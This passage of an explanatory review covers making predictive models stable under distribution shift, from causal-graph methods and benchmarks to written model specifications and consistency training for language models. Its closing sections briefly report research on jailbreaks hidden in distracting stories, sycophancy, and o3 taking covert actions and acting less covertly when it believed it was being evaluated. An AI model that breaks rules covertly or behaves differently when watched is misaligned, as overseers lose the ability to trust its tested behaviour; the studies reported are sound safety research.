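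Without that record, the modeller has to drop asthma. The modeller also has to drop symptoms that reveal asthma, such as wheezing, because the path from wheezing to death runs through asthma and then through the same unstable edge. The resulting model no longer predicts a lower risk for asthma patients than for others, but it can't identify them as being in particular danger. According to Caruana and colleagues, asthma patients who stay out of hospital have a much higher risk than average.

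### Three ways to remove an unstable edge

Dropping features is only one way to make a model stable. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, compare it with another, using a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Smoking, which the data do not record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are at risk of heart disease:

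smoking → cancer → chest pain 
smoking → aspirin → chest pain

Prescription habits differ between hospitals, so the arrow from smoking to aspirin is unstable.

**Conditioning** means choosing a set of features for which the theorem holds. It doesn't hold for aspirin alone, because aspirin's link to cancer runs through smoking and the unstable arrow. It doesn't hold for chest pain alone, which depends partly on aspirin, or for both features together, which leave the path through smoking open. The model must therefore use neither feature and predict the same risk for every patient. Conditioning needs only the graph and ordinary data, but it can discard much stable information along with the unstable edge.

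**Intervening** keeps more. The model treats the patient's aspirin use as if someone had assigned it without regard to smoking, which removes every arrow into aspirin. The notation for this is do(aspirin), and the prediction becomes:

P(cancer | chest pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin)

Neither factor on the right involves prescription habits. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of patients have cancer. Among patients not taking aspirin, 80% of those with cancer and 20% of those without it have chest pain. Among patients taking aspirin, the figures are 60% and 5%. A patient with chest pain then has a 31% chance of cancer without aspirin and a 57% chance with it. The model uses aspirin to interpret the pain, but no longer treats aspirin as a sign of smoking.

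This approach also assumes that the probabilities in its formula can be calculated from the training data. They describe a hypothetical world in which someone assigns aspirin, and hidden common causes can make them impossible to calculate. When the calculation is possible, statisticians call the quantity identifiable.

**Computing a counterfactual** can remove a single arrow from the graph. Suppose smoking affects aspirin use in the same way everywhere, but hospitals differ in how often they give aspirin to patients because of their cancer. Intervening on aspirin use would remove both arrows into it, while computing whether this patient would have taken aspirin without having cancer removes only the unstable arrow from cancer. The result still carries information about smoking, and therefore about cancer.

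To answer such questions, a modeller usually has to assume the mathematical form of the mechanisms. For example, if a linear model says that each tablet lowers a pain score by two points, a patient who scores 3 after two tablets would have scored 7 without them. But the true effect may not be linear, and Subbaswamy and colleagues warn that even experiments cannot verify every counterfactual claim.

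The three operations form a hierarchy. Any stable prediction that conditioning can produce can also be written as an intervention, and any that intervening can produce can also be written as a counterfactual. So if no stable counterfactual prediction exists, the other two operations can't produce a stable prediction either. If only conditioning fails, as in the aspirin example, an intervention or a counterfactual may still work.

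### The surgery estimator

Subbaswamy and colleagues turned intervening into an algorithm, which they call the graph surgery estimator. It works as follows:

1. The modeller draws the causal graph, including any hidden variables, and marks the mutable variables.
2. The algorithm replaces each hidden common cause with a two-headed arrow between the variables it affects. In the example, this gives aspirin ↔ cancer.
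3. It goes through every subset of the features that are not mutable. For each one, it writes down the prediction of the target from that subset under an intervention on all the mutable variables.
4. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, checks whether the training data determine that prediction. If so, it returns a formula.
5. The surgery estimator fits each formula with ordinary statistical models, measures its error on held-out training data and returns the one with the lowest error. If there are no formulas, it reports failure.

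Its inventors prove that any predictor the algorithm returns is stable, and that if it fails, no stable predictor of this type exists. The algorithm can work even when the target's mechanism changes, for example because cancer is more common in some places. In that case no subset of the features gives a stable prediction of cancer, but P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin) is still stable. As with invariant causal prediction, the search becomes slow when there are many features.

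The last step can pick the wrong candidate, because a stable formula may still have a different error in each environment. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, construct an example with one training environment and two later ones, in which the algorithm chooses between two candidates. The first always predicts the average and has a squared error of 2/3 in all three environments. The second has an error of 1/4 in training, then 3/4 and 2/3 in the later environments. The algorithm returns the second because its training error is lower, even though its worst-case error is higher. A correct graph is therefore not enough to ensure the lowest worst-case error. The example does not contradict the worst-case guarantees that Subbaswamy and colleagues proved, because it does not meet their conditions.

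The first experiment on real data was inconclusive. The methods predicted hourly bicycle rentals from the weather, using 17,379 records from two years. In each of eight tests, they trained on three seasons of a year and predicted the fourth. The researchers guessed the causal graph and declared temperature, humidity and wind speed mutable. Surgery had a lower error than ordinary regression in four of the tests. In the test where ordinary regression had its highest error, 47.7, surgery's error was 54.8. Anchor regression, which protects only against shifts up to a chosen size, was best or tied for best in five tests. Seasonal changes in weather may be too small to justify protection against arbitrarily large shifts.

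### I-SPEC: learning part of the graph from data

Modellers rarely know the whole graph. In *I-SPEC*, Subbaswamy and Saria (2020) therefore learn what they can of it from data and ask the developer only which changes to guard against. Their method pools datasets from several environments and adds a variable that records which environment each case came from. A search algorithm then tests which variables are independent of each other. The result is a partial graph that leaves the direction of some arrows undetermined because several graphs fit the data equally well.

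The partial graph also shows which mechanisms may have differed between the datasets. The developer reviews these and declares some variables mutable. I-SPEC then searches for predictions that are stable in every graph compatible with the partial one, and returns the most accurate one.

Subbaswamy and Saria tested I-SPEC on data from 24,787 intensive-care patients at three hospitals, using it to predict death. To create a harmful shift, they added an artificial feature for the time of day of laboratory measurements. Death was associated with morning measurements at Hospital 1 and night measurements at Hospital 3, and had no association with timing at Hospital 2. The search found 12 variables whose mechanisms might differ between hospitals, but the researchers declared only measurement time and type of admission mutable. They reasoned that administrative habits should not affect a patient's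 predicted risk. But a difference in blood bicarbonate might come from a difference in treatment, and they thought predictions should respond to that.

The table gives the median results for models trained at Hospital 1. Each number is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
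|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protection against the two declared shifts | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |
| Protection against all 12 possible shifts | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Protecting against every detected difference, which Subbaswamy and Saria regard as the default of purely data-driven methods, harmed performance more than the shift did. Protecting against only the differences they selected gained 0.01 to 0.02 at the new hospitals and lost 0.05 at the original one. The test favours I-SPEC because the researchers had created the main shift, so they knew what to declare, and because they learned the graph from all three hospitals, including the two they tested the models on.

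### When stability is worth its cost

A small example shows what a modeller gives up for stability. A target Y has an average of zero and a variance of 1, and two features depend on it:

V = Y + noise 
X = bY + noise

Both noise terms have variance 1. In the training data b = 1, but the modeller has marked the arrow from Y to X as unstable. The ordinary model uses both features and predicts (V + X)/3, with an average squared error of 1/3. The stable model uses only V and predicts V/2, with an error of 1/2 for any b. If b becomes −1, the ordinary model's error rises to 11/9.

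For any other value of b, the ordinary model's error is ((2 − b)² + 2)/9, so it does better than the stable model when b is between about 0.42 and 3.58. The relation between Y and X can lose more than half its strength before the stable model becomes the better choice.

Suppose that b will either stay at 1 or, with probability p, become −1. The ordinary model's expected error is then (1 − p)/3 + 11p/9, which is greater than 1/2 only if p is greater than 3/16, or about 19%. Someone who wants the lowest average error therefore needs a forecast of p, while someone who wants the lowest worst-case error chooses the stable model whenever p is above zero. A modeller who marks an arrow as unstable records that it may change, but not how likely that is or how much risk is acceptable.

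*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes a method for attitudes between these two, called quantile risk minimization. The user chooses a probability and looks for the model with the lowest error bound that holds with that probability. If the chance of reversal is 10%, a user who chooses 80% should use both features, while one who chooses 95% should use only V.

Subbaswamy and colleagues, who developed the graphical approach, found the same trade-off in their own experiments. In a simulation, they drew the strength of an unstable edge from a bell curve centred on its training value and made the curve progressively wider. The unstable model did better on average for the narrowest 66% of the curves, but its worst case was always worse. They also returned to the bicycle data, training on one season and testing on the other three. They compared a model that used all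 the weather features with one that used only humidity and wind speed, which a statistical test, rather than a causal graph, had selected as stable. The full model had a lower average error in the new seasons (51, compared with 58), but its errors spanned a range of 105, compared with 35 for the stable model.

The 2022 paper by Subbaswamy and colleagues shows that which model has the best worst case also depends on how error is measured. The researchers used records of 278,947 emergency hospital visits to predict sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hospitals differ in how readily they order a laboratory test for patients with sepsis, and the researchers simulated different policies by reweighting the records. They compared a model that intervenes on test orders with a counterfactual model trained for the least favourable policy. Under squared error, the counterfactual model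 had the best worst case, but only slightly. The intervening model improved noticeably when hospitals ordered more tests for sepsis patients, and the researchers thought it might be preferable on average. Under log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily, the counterfactual model did worse than the intervening one and no longer had the best worst case.

### Counterfactual invariance and the direction of causation

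The methods above need a graph whose nodes are measured quantities, so they suit hospital records better than text or photographs. Veitch and colleagues require only that the modeller name one attribute Z that should not affect the prediction, such as the sentiment of a review, and state how Z, the text and the target are causally related. In theory, the text then divides into a part that Z affects and a part that it does not, and the modeller doesn't have to say which words belong to which part. A counterfactually invariant model uses only the part that Z does not affect.

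Invariance cannot be checked directly, because nobody can observe the same review as its author would have written it in a different mood. Veitch and colleagues instead derive a pattern that any invariant model must show in ordinary data. The pattern depends on whether the text causes the target or the reverse.

Readers decide whether a product review is helpful after reading it, so the text causes the target. Sentiment and helpfulness may still share a hidden cause. For example, people who review books may be more cheerful than people who review clothes, and readers of book reviews may be more generous with their votes. In the graph that Veitch and colleagues assume, the part of the text that sentiment does not affect is unrelated to sentiment. An invariant model's predictions f(X) must therefore have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews:

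f(X) is independent of Z

With star ratings, the direction is reversed, because reviewers write the text to explain the rating they have in mind. Let Z be the genre of a film, and suppose that 70% of reviews of romantic comedies are favourable but only 40% of reviews of horror films. A model that recovers every rating perfectly will make favourable predictions for 70% of one group and 40% of the other, even if it ignores every word about genre. Forcing the two percentages to be equal would make it misread some reviews. The right requirement compares only reviews with the same true rating:

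f(X) is independent of Z, given Y

This second requirement can also apply when the text causes the target, if the correlation comes from how the data were selected and some further conditions hold. When Z is a protected attribute such as sex, the two requirements match two well-known definitions of fairness that are usually incompatible.

Experiments confirmed that the choice matters. Veitch and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, on Amazon reviews, with a penalty for violating one requirement or the other. In one experiment, they attached an artificial marker to the words "the" and "a" and then switched it. The penalty that matched the causal direction reduced the share of predictions that flipped to 1.4%, while the mismatched penalty got no lower than 2.8%. In another, the model predicted from a review whether the product was clothing, and the researchers swapped positive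 and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the swap.

Passing the statistical test is necessary for a model to be invariant, but not sufficient. Invariance can also exclude useful information. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer, more detailed review that is more helpful, and an invariant model ignores this link between enthusiasm and helpfulness even if it holds everywhere. Veitch and colleagues say analysts have to judge whether such a dependence is spurious in their own application.

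Wang and Veitch (2022), in *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning*, extend the analysis to several environments in which nobody has named Z. They discuss a system that screened photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease at 11 clinics in Thailand, where lighting, worn cameras and inconsistent use of eye drops affected the pictures. For shifts in which such nuisances have a changing, non-causal link to the target, they prove that only three families of causal structure are possible. In their examples, a different quantity stays constant in each, where C is the part of the input that the nuisances do not affect:

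- P(C | Y), when the disease causes what the photograph shows
- P(C), when readers judge the helpfulness of a review
- P(Y | C), when C consists of the causes of the target

Each popular training method enforces one kind of invariance, and a method that suits one causal structure can fail on another. So even a developer who lets the data determine the nuisances must still know the direction of causation.

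### Wrong graphs and disputed graphs

The obvious objection is that causal graphs are subjective and often wrong. Subbaswamy and colleagues call the reliance on a known graph the main limitation of their framework. A whole graph becomes hard to specify with confidence as the number of variables grows, and one missing or reversed arrow can make a supposedly stable prediction unstable. The guarantee then fails in practice, and users may trust the model more than they would have trusted one without a guarantee.

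Even the graph for the asthma example may be incomplete. A later account of the project, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, adds that asthma patients probably pay more attention to their breathing and seek care sooner, which is a second reason they survived. A model given data on who went to intensive care could still learn from this behaviour that asthma is protective. Someone would have to decide whether patients will keep seeking care early wherever the model is used.

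Kühne and colleagues found an error in the causal graph of a much simpler system, a light tunnel. This is a laboratory device with a coloured light source and sensors along its length, and its makers provide a partial causal graph for it. In the graph that seemed natural, the sensor readings are related only through the settings of the light source. Statistical tests rejected this in most of the training environments. The researchers suspect a hidden influence on all the sensors, such as background light. Under the original graph, predictions should use the light settings alone. The corrected graph adds two sensor readings, which lowered the errors. A method that used data from three environments and no graph selected the same features as the corrected graph.

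This result supports the data-driven approach, but it also supports drawing the graph. The researchers could discover the mistake because the graph specified which readings should be independent. Subbaswamy and colleagues make the related point that users of invariant risk minimization cannot say which shifts the finished model withstands, whereas users of a graph can consult the list of marked arrows. A hospital considering buying a model can compare that list with its own practices, and a doctor who notices a missing arrow can object. Modellers who disagree can also compute the prediction under each proposed graph, or accept only a prediction that is stable under all of them, although the second option usually uses less information.

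Tests on existing data can show that an arrow is missing, but not which arrows will change. People have to argue about that, as they already do without graphs. Kühne and colleagues describe a case from American credit scoring. Some companies charge applicants a fee to be added, in name only, to a stranger's old, well-kept credit card account. The account's good history then appears in the applicant's record, though the applicant is no more likely to repay a loan. In 2007 the scoring company FICO announced that its next model would ignore all accounts on which a person was only an authorized user. But federal rules require lenders to consider accounts that applicants share with a spouse, and credit records do not show which authorized users are spouses. After warnings that the change might break those rules, FICO kept the accounts in the model but gave them less weight. According to research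 that Kühne and colleagues cite, leaving these accounts out has no statistically detectable effect on overall accuracy, but it makes predictions significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own.

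## Requiring no invariance: keep every feature that predicts

Engineers who require no invariance train the model in the ordinary way on all the data they have recorded, and it uses whatever predicts the target. A model that instead ignores a predictive feature, such as authorized-user accounts in credit scoring, makes more mistakes from its first day in use, in exchange for protection against a change that may never happen.

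Dropping a feature can even make a model less stable. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of young workers have a degree in one region and 20% in another. In both regions, 80% of young graduates and 20% of other young workers have a high income. A cautious modeller might keep age but exclude education, since income also affects who can afford to study. In the first region, 68% of young workers have a high income, so a model trained there on age alone predicts a high income for all of them. It is right for 68% of young workers in that region and 32% in the second. A model that also uses education is right for 80% in both.

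*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a general version of this argument. If environments differ only in how common each combination of feature values is, the classifier that makes the fewest errors in one environment also makes the fewest in the others. Standard methods often come close to that classifier on tables with few columns, so it makes sense to approximate it using every available feature.

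### Sixteen tasks and three sets of features

Nastl and Hardt tested the policy on 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They took most of the tasks from the TableShift benchmark, along with its division of the data into environments.

For each task, they sorted the features using published research, government sources and advice from a medical practitioner. They counted a feature as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and the target could hardly affect it. A wider "arguably causal" set also included features that may be effects as well as causes, and features whose influence is plausible but uncertain. They counted a feature as anti-causal if the target almost certainly affects it and the reverse is hard to argue.

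In the diabetes task, the causal features were sex, education, marital status and past smoking. Obesity, diet and exercise were only arguably causal, because a diagnosis gives people a reason to change how they live. High blood pressure and heart disease were anti-causal, because diabetes makes them more likely. The table shows how many features each set contained for three of the tasks.

| Task | What separates the environments | All | Arguably causal | Causal | Anti-causal |
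|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | Race | 25 | 17 | 4 | 6 |
| Income | US region, with New England held out | 23 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| Unemployment | Education, with people without a high school diploma held out | 26 | 21 | 11 | 3 |

The researchers trained about 42,000 models, including tree-based models, neural networks and methods designed for robustness or invariance. They tuned and selected the models on data from the training environments, then measured accuracy on new cases from those environments and from the held-out one.

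In all 16 tasks, models with every feature had the highest accuracy in both places, or tied for it within the margin of error. After the move, accuracy fell by less for the causal models than for the full models in only one task, predicting deaths in hospital, and there the causal models gave the more common answer every time. In seven tasks, accuracy fell by significantly less for the full models.

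The most surprising result was that adding anti-causal features to the causal ones raised accuracy in the held-out environment in all five tasks that had them. In two of those tasks, a model that used only anti-causal features did extremely badly in that environment.

Methods that look for invariance automatically did not help. IRM and four related methods could be run on the eight tasks with enough training environments, and none of the methods beat an ordinary model trained on the arguably causal features. Invariant causal prediction found causes in only one of six tasks. Another search algorithm listed the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, which reverses cause and effect.

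To check that mistakes in sorting the features had not produced the result, Nastl and Hardt moved single features in and out of the sets and tried 500 random subsets for each task. The only exceptions came from predicting whether a student would answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill the question tested raised accuracy in the new environment. The skill is clearly a cause of the outcome, so this exception does not support causal selection.

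### How far the result reaches

The causal sets were small, and in seven tasks the models trained on them did little more than predict the majority answer, so part of the finding is that models with little information predict badly. The arguably causal sets make a fairer comparison. The full models were still at least as accurate as the models trained on these sets, but in 15 of the 16 tasks both lost indistinguishable amounts of accuracy when the distribution shifted. There is good evidence that the extra features did not reduce stability in these tasks, but weaker evidence that they increased it. The accuracy gains also varied, and in the diabetes task they were around one percentage point or less.

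The theory behind causal prediction guarantees the best worst-case performance if the data include all the direct causes of the target, the target's mechanism stays the same, and the other variables can shift by any amount. Nastl and Hardt do not claim to refute this theory. In their simulations, causal features did better only after a strong shift. They doubt that ordinary tables of data meet the theory's conditions, partly because causal effects themselves vary. Smaller classes, for instance, improved teaching outcomes much more in Tennessee than in California.

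They conclude that it is now up to supporters of causal methods to produce real datasets on which those methods succeed. They name two promising candidates, the pneumonia task and the prediction of hospital deaths across a change in the hospital's information system.

### Comparisons on images and text

Image researchers had reached a similar result earlier. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test suite covering 14 algorithms and seven image datasets, and found that no specialized method consistently beat carefully tuned ordinary training. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), DomainBed showed that the gains in earlier papers had come largely from inconsistent evaluation.

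*An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) found conditions under which specialized methods do outperform ordinary training. The researchers added an artificial shortcut to hospital data and reversed it in the test data. The specialized methods did significantly better only when the shortcut was so strong that ordinary models relied on it completely. Even then, the specialized methods did much worse than an ordinary model trained on data without the shortcut.

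By 2026, some specialized methods outperformed ordinary training on standard image tests, but IRM did not. In one such test, PACS, a model must recognize objects in a style of picture absent from its training data. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports average accuracies of 83.8% for ordinary training, 81.1% for IRM and 87.3% for the best method, GMoE, which divides the work among specialized parts of a network. IRM trailed ordinary training most on sketches, scoring 71.1% against 77.1%.

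Much of the recent progress may come from pretraining on huge collections of web images. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* that every method they evaluated struggled on images that the pretrained model had not already learned to match with their labels.

Removing features that vary between datasets can also remove information a classifier needs. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) examines classifiers that detect malicious prompts to language models. One of them had a gap of 8.4 percentage points between its standard test results and its results on datasets left out of training. Seven standard remedies changed the results on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst remedy deleted the part of the model's internal representation that identifies which dataset a prompt came from. That part overlaps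 with the part that identifies malice, so deleting it damages both.

### Benchmarks without a harmful shift

Keeping every predictive feature will be the best strategy on any test without a shift large enough to make it fail. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that most leading benchmarks lack such a shift. On these benchmarks, models that are more accurate in the training environments are usually more accurate in the new one too, a pattern called accuracy on the line. If the shortcuts that raise training accuracy failed in the new environment, this pattern should disappear.

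Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a shift that would make a model using every predictive feature fail. In a collection of lung X-rays, many images of collapsed lungs also showed the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. A model that looks for the tube will do well on similar images but miss collapsed lungs in untreated patients.

A valid benchmark therefore has to weaken or reverse the shortcut. According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a related workshop paper, the non-causal correlations must either reverse outside the training environments or have their signal become sufficiently weak there relative to the noise.

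A short calculation gives a sense of how weak that is. Lin, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Why Linear Models Can Still Work in a Complex and Changing World*, use it to explain when a simple model beats a flexible one, but the algebra works for any part of a prediction that is uncorrelated with the rest. Let g be the amount that a feature adds to the prediction, and suppose that the correct amount in the new environment is a·g. If the inputs are otherwise distributed as before, the feature's contribution to the average squared error is:

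- if the model keeps it: (1 − a)² × the average of g²
- if the model drops it: a² × the average of g²

Dropping the feature reduces the error only if a is below one half. If the association keeps 80% of its strength (a = 0.8), the multipliers are 0.04 for keeping the feature and 0.64 for dropping it. If the association reverses completely (a = -1), they are 4 and 1. A benchmark in which every shortcut keeps 80% of its strength will favour ordinary training by a wide margin, but provides no evidence about how it performs under a reversal.

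Salaudeen and colleagues audited the leading datasets and found accuracy on the line in most of them. They recommend building benchmarks from natural interventions, such as a pandemic, which can change many associations at once.

A defender of keeping every feature can object that this standard decides the result in advance, since a benchmark qualifies only if relying on the shortcut does harm there. The objection is partly right, because these benchmarks test whether a method still works under a harmful shift and cannot show how often such shifts occur. Nastl and Hardt's tasks are better evidence on frequency, because nobody built them to contain a reversal. But the 16 tasks were ones that researchers had at hand, so they are not a representative sample of the settings where people use models.

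### Harm that an average hides

A benchmark's average score can also hide a harmful shift. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained up to 4,200 models per dataset and recorded which test examples each model classified correctly. They then used an algorithm to search for groups of test examples where the models that did best in the training environments tended to do worst. They found each group with one set of models and checked it with another.

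On chest X-rays from a new hospital system, accuracy in training environments had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on the full test set, but −0.60 with accuracy on a group containing about three quarters of that set. Groups with a correlation of −0.3 or lower made up about half of a dataset of online comments but only 6% of PACS. Difficulty alone doesn't explain the pattern, because the correlation was only weak on the examples that models most often got wrong.

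Both X-ray figures can be true because models that were better overall gained more on the remaining quarter of examples than they lost on the other three quarters. In particular, they did worse on patients with conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest. A clinic that treats many such patients might choose a different model from a general hospital. The three-quarters figure should be read with some caution, though, because the algorithm selected those examples for the negative correlation, and no real hospital has exactly that mix of patients.

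### Using information that varies

Some recent methods keep information that varies between environments and try to limit the damage it can do. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, start from a case where invariance is generally impossible. If hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, the same X-ray has a different chance of a positive label in each. Their model gives every hospital its own adjustment:

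P(pneumonia | X-ray x, hospital e) = s(f(x) + γₑ)

Here f(x) is a score computed from the picture, γₑ raises or lowers all scores in hospital e, and s turns the result into a probability. The model treats the adjustments γₑ as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the training hospitals. For a new hospital, whose adjustment is unknown, it averages over the curve. Because γₑ accounts for overall differences between hospitals, f is less likely to rely on features that only reveal which hospital took the picture.

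Slavutsky and Blei tried this on a version of Colored MNIST in which colour influences the label by an amount that varies between environments. Their method came closer to the best possible accuracy than ordinary training or IRM in every test environment, even where the effect of colour reversed. It also had the highest accuracy on four tasks of predicting how molecules behave in laboratory tests, although the other methods' results varied so much between runs that the size of the advantage is uncertain. The method is designed to perform well on average in environments like those already seen, so it does not protect against the worst case. A single adjustment per hospital also cannot fully represent a feature whose meaning changes from one hospital to the next.

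In *Beyond Invariance*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) decide separately for each part of a model's internal representation whether it must stay invariant. Their method, FaShift, handles data that combine several forms, such as speech, text and video. It splits the representation into factors and replaces one factor at a time with values from similar cases in another environment. It then measures how much the prediction changes and how much that effect varies between pairs of environments.

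| Effect on the prediction | Variation between environments | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Any | Remove the factor |
| Large | Small | Keep it |
| Large | Large | Reduce its weight |

On three datasets with shifted test data, FaShift was 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points more accurate than the best competing method with reported results. Its diagnosis measures how much a factor changes the model's prediction, but doesn't check whether the change makes the prediction more accurate. A model could rely on colour to the same degree everywhere, and so be judged stable, even if the relation between colour and the true label reversed. Someone must also set the thresholds that separate small from large.

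### The choice of test

Keeping every predictive feature still involves deciding which shifts matter, because the claim that it works better depends on the test. IRM loses to ordinary training by 2.7 points on PACS and beats it by about 50 on Colored MNIST. A team that treats one of these as the relevant test has made that decision. Similarly, testing an income model on held-out data from New England shows whether it works in another region, but gives little information about whether it will work after a recession.

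Which features are available depends on earlier decisions about what to record. The diabetes data had 25 features, while the data on hospital deaths had 7,491. Using accuracy as the measure is also a choice, since accuracy counts every mistake equally and leaves out any moral reason to drop a feature that predicts well.

### Evidence that would settle the dispute

The main disagreement is about how often the correlations that models rely on weaken or reverse after deployment. Records of deployed systems could provide better evidence on this than more benchmarks. Useful records would include how strongly each important feature correlated with the target during training and in each later period. Engineers could also train a second model without the suspect features, run it on the same cases without acting on its predictions, and compare the two models' errors.

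Enough of these records would show how often associations fall below about half their original strength, and how much accuracy the restricted model loses in the meantime. Both quantities are needed to assess the earlier trade-off between stability and average accuracy. Changes in hospital record systems and the disruption of a pandemic are good places to start, and they could also supply the real datasets that Nastl and Hardt ask for.

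The records would still be incomplete. Organizations retrain or withdraw models that fail, so the longest records would tend to come from systems whose correlations held. A model can also change the outcomes used to judge it, as when a prediction of low risk leads a doctor to withhold treatment. Some of the most serious failures would never appear, because a team that foresees the danger, as in the pneumonia project, does not deploy the model.

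## Letting the developer decide: written specifications for language models

The methods described so far assume a target, such as a diagnosis or a star rating, that engineers can count errors against. A general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude has no single target, because the same model marks homework, explains blood tests and drafts speeches, and people disagree about the best answer to many of these requests. Its developer therefore writes down which differences should not change an answer. These are usually the user's name, stated opinion and political side, the wording of the question, and whether the conversation looks like a test.

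Such a requirement compares two prompts. Let x be a prompt and x′ the same prompt with one detail changed. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the requirement concerns how likely each answer is:

P(answer | x) ≈ P(answer | x′)

This is a form of the counterfactual invariance that Veitch and colleagues studied, but it is easier to test, because a tester can type the same question under two names. The definition has the same weakness as before: a model that refuses every request satisfies it. Someone also has to decide whether the facts, the score, the tone or every word of the answer must match.

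### What the developers have written

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. The October 2025 version contains three requirements of this kind.

| What should not affect the answer | What must stay the same | Who can override the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details and protected traits | The standards applied to similar cases, unless law or context requires a difference | Nobody outside OpenAI |
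| The phrasing of a factual question, or the user's own view | The facts in the answer | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |
| Political side | A balanced account of contested questions | Developers and users, by explicit instruction |

In the example for the first rule, two students, Mike and Maria, submit identically worded proofs of the Pythagorean theorem. Giving Mike 5 out of 5 and Maria 4.5 would violate the rule. Under the third rule, the model should present the main arguments for and against raising taxes on the wealthy without taking a side, but it should plainly say that slavery and genocide are wrong.

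Political balance is only a default. A business that builds a product on the model can instruct it to argue against affirmative action, and the product's users may not know. OpenAI accepts this in order to give businesses wide latitude. For ChatGPT itself, OpenAI promises in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) never to use its own hidden instructions to intentionally compromise objectivity.

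OpenAI has revised the document since then, most recently on October 29, 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the new version similar to its predecessor in philosophy and practice, with the ranking of instructions fundamentally unchanged. The new version also requires the model to treat the side effects of its actions as real unless someone explicitly tells it otherwise, even when a task looks like an evaluation. Users and outside developers cannot override this rule.

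Any OpenAI employee can propose a change to the document. Dozens have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final text. The company also collects public comments, but outsiders have no vote.

Anthropic announced in January 2026 that it would train Claude on an 84-page "constitution" meant to instil good judgment, instead of hard-coding a list of rules, according to *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026). Two of its passages call for sameness. Claude should behave the same whether or not anyone is observing it, and by default it should give balanced information on contested political questions. The constitution also rejects false balance, so it does not call for equal treatment of claims with unequal evidence. Anthropic's staff wrote it, and the company can revise it.

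In September 2026, Microsoft released a 37-page draft code of conduct, which it intends to use to guide the development of models from 2027. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes the draft as focused on human control.

### Training a model to give the same answer

Writing a rule does not make a model follow it. One way to train an invariance directly is consistency training, which works on pairs of prompts:

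1. Engineers take a plain prompt x, such as a multiple-choice question.
2. They write a variant x′ that adds something the model should ignore, such as "I think the answer is B, but I'm curious what you think."
3. The model answers the plain prompt, and they save its answer, a.
4. They train the model to give the saved answer to the variant, by minimizing −log P(a | x′).
5. They repeat this for many pairs, then test the model on questions and kinds of variant that it did not see in training.

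A second version makes the network's internal activations on the variant resemble those on the plain prompt, instead of matching the words of the answer.

Neither version of the method needs anyone to supply the correct answer, which keeps its cost down. But if the model answers the plain prompt wrongly, the training teaches it to repeat the mistake when it sees the variant. The method also needs a plain prompt to copy from. Developers can get one by removing an added opinion, but if one prompt asks for an argument for gun control and another asks for an argument against it, neither is the plain version. For politics, developers therefore have to compare the quality of the two answers instead of copying one.

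The pairs do the same work as the environments in invariant risk minimization, except that engineers have to name the unwanted influence in advance.

Some evidence suggests that the effect extends beyond the influences that engineers name. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to ignore one kind of influence. On tasks left out of training, this cut the rate of reasoning biased by that influence by 86%. For eight other kinds of influence that the training had not included, the average reduction was only 37%.

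*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to requests that hide a harmful question inside a distracting story. The success rate of one set of these requests against Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8% to 2.9%. Both studies used models that are now old, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current ones.

OpenAI acknowledges that a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. A model that gives Mike's and Maria's proofs the same mark might have learned to ignore names, or it might have learned that two proofs with different names are probably a test.

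The second possibility is hard to rule out, because any experiment on it is itself a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 model to follow written rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking an instruction. Across a wide range of test situations unlike those in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being evaluated, so the researchers could not rule out that this belief explained part of the improvement.

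### How much do answers change?

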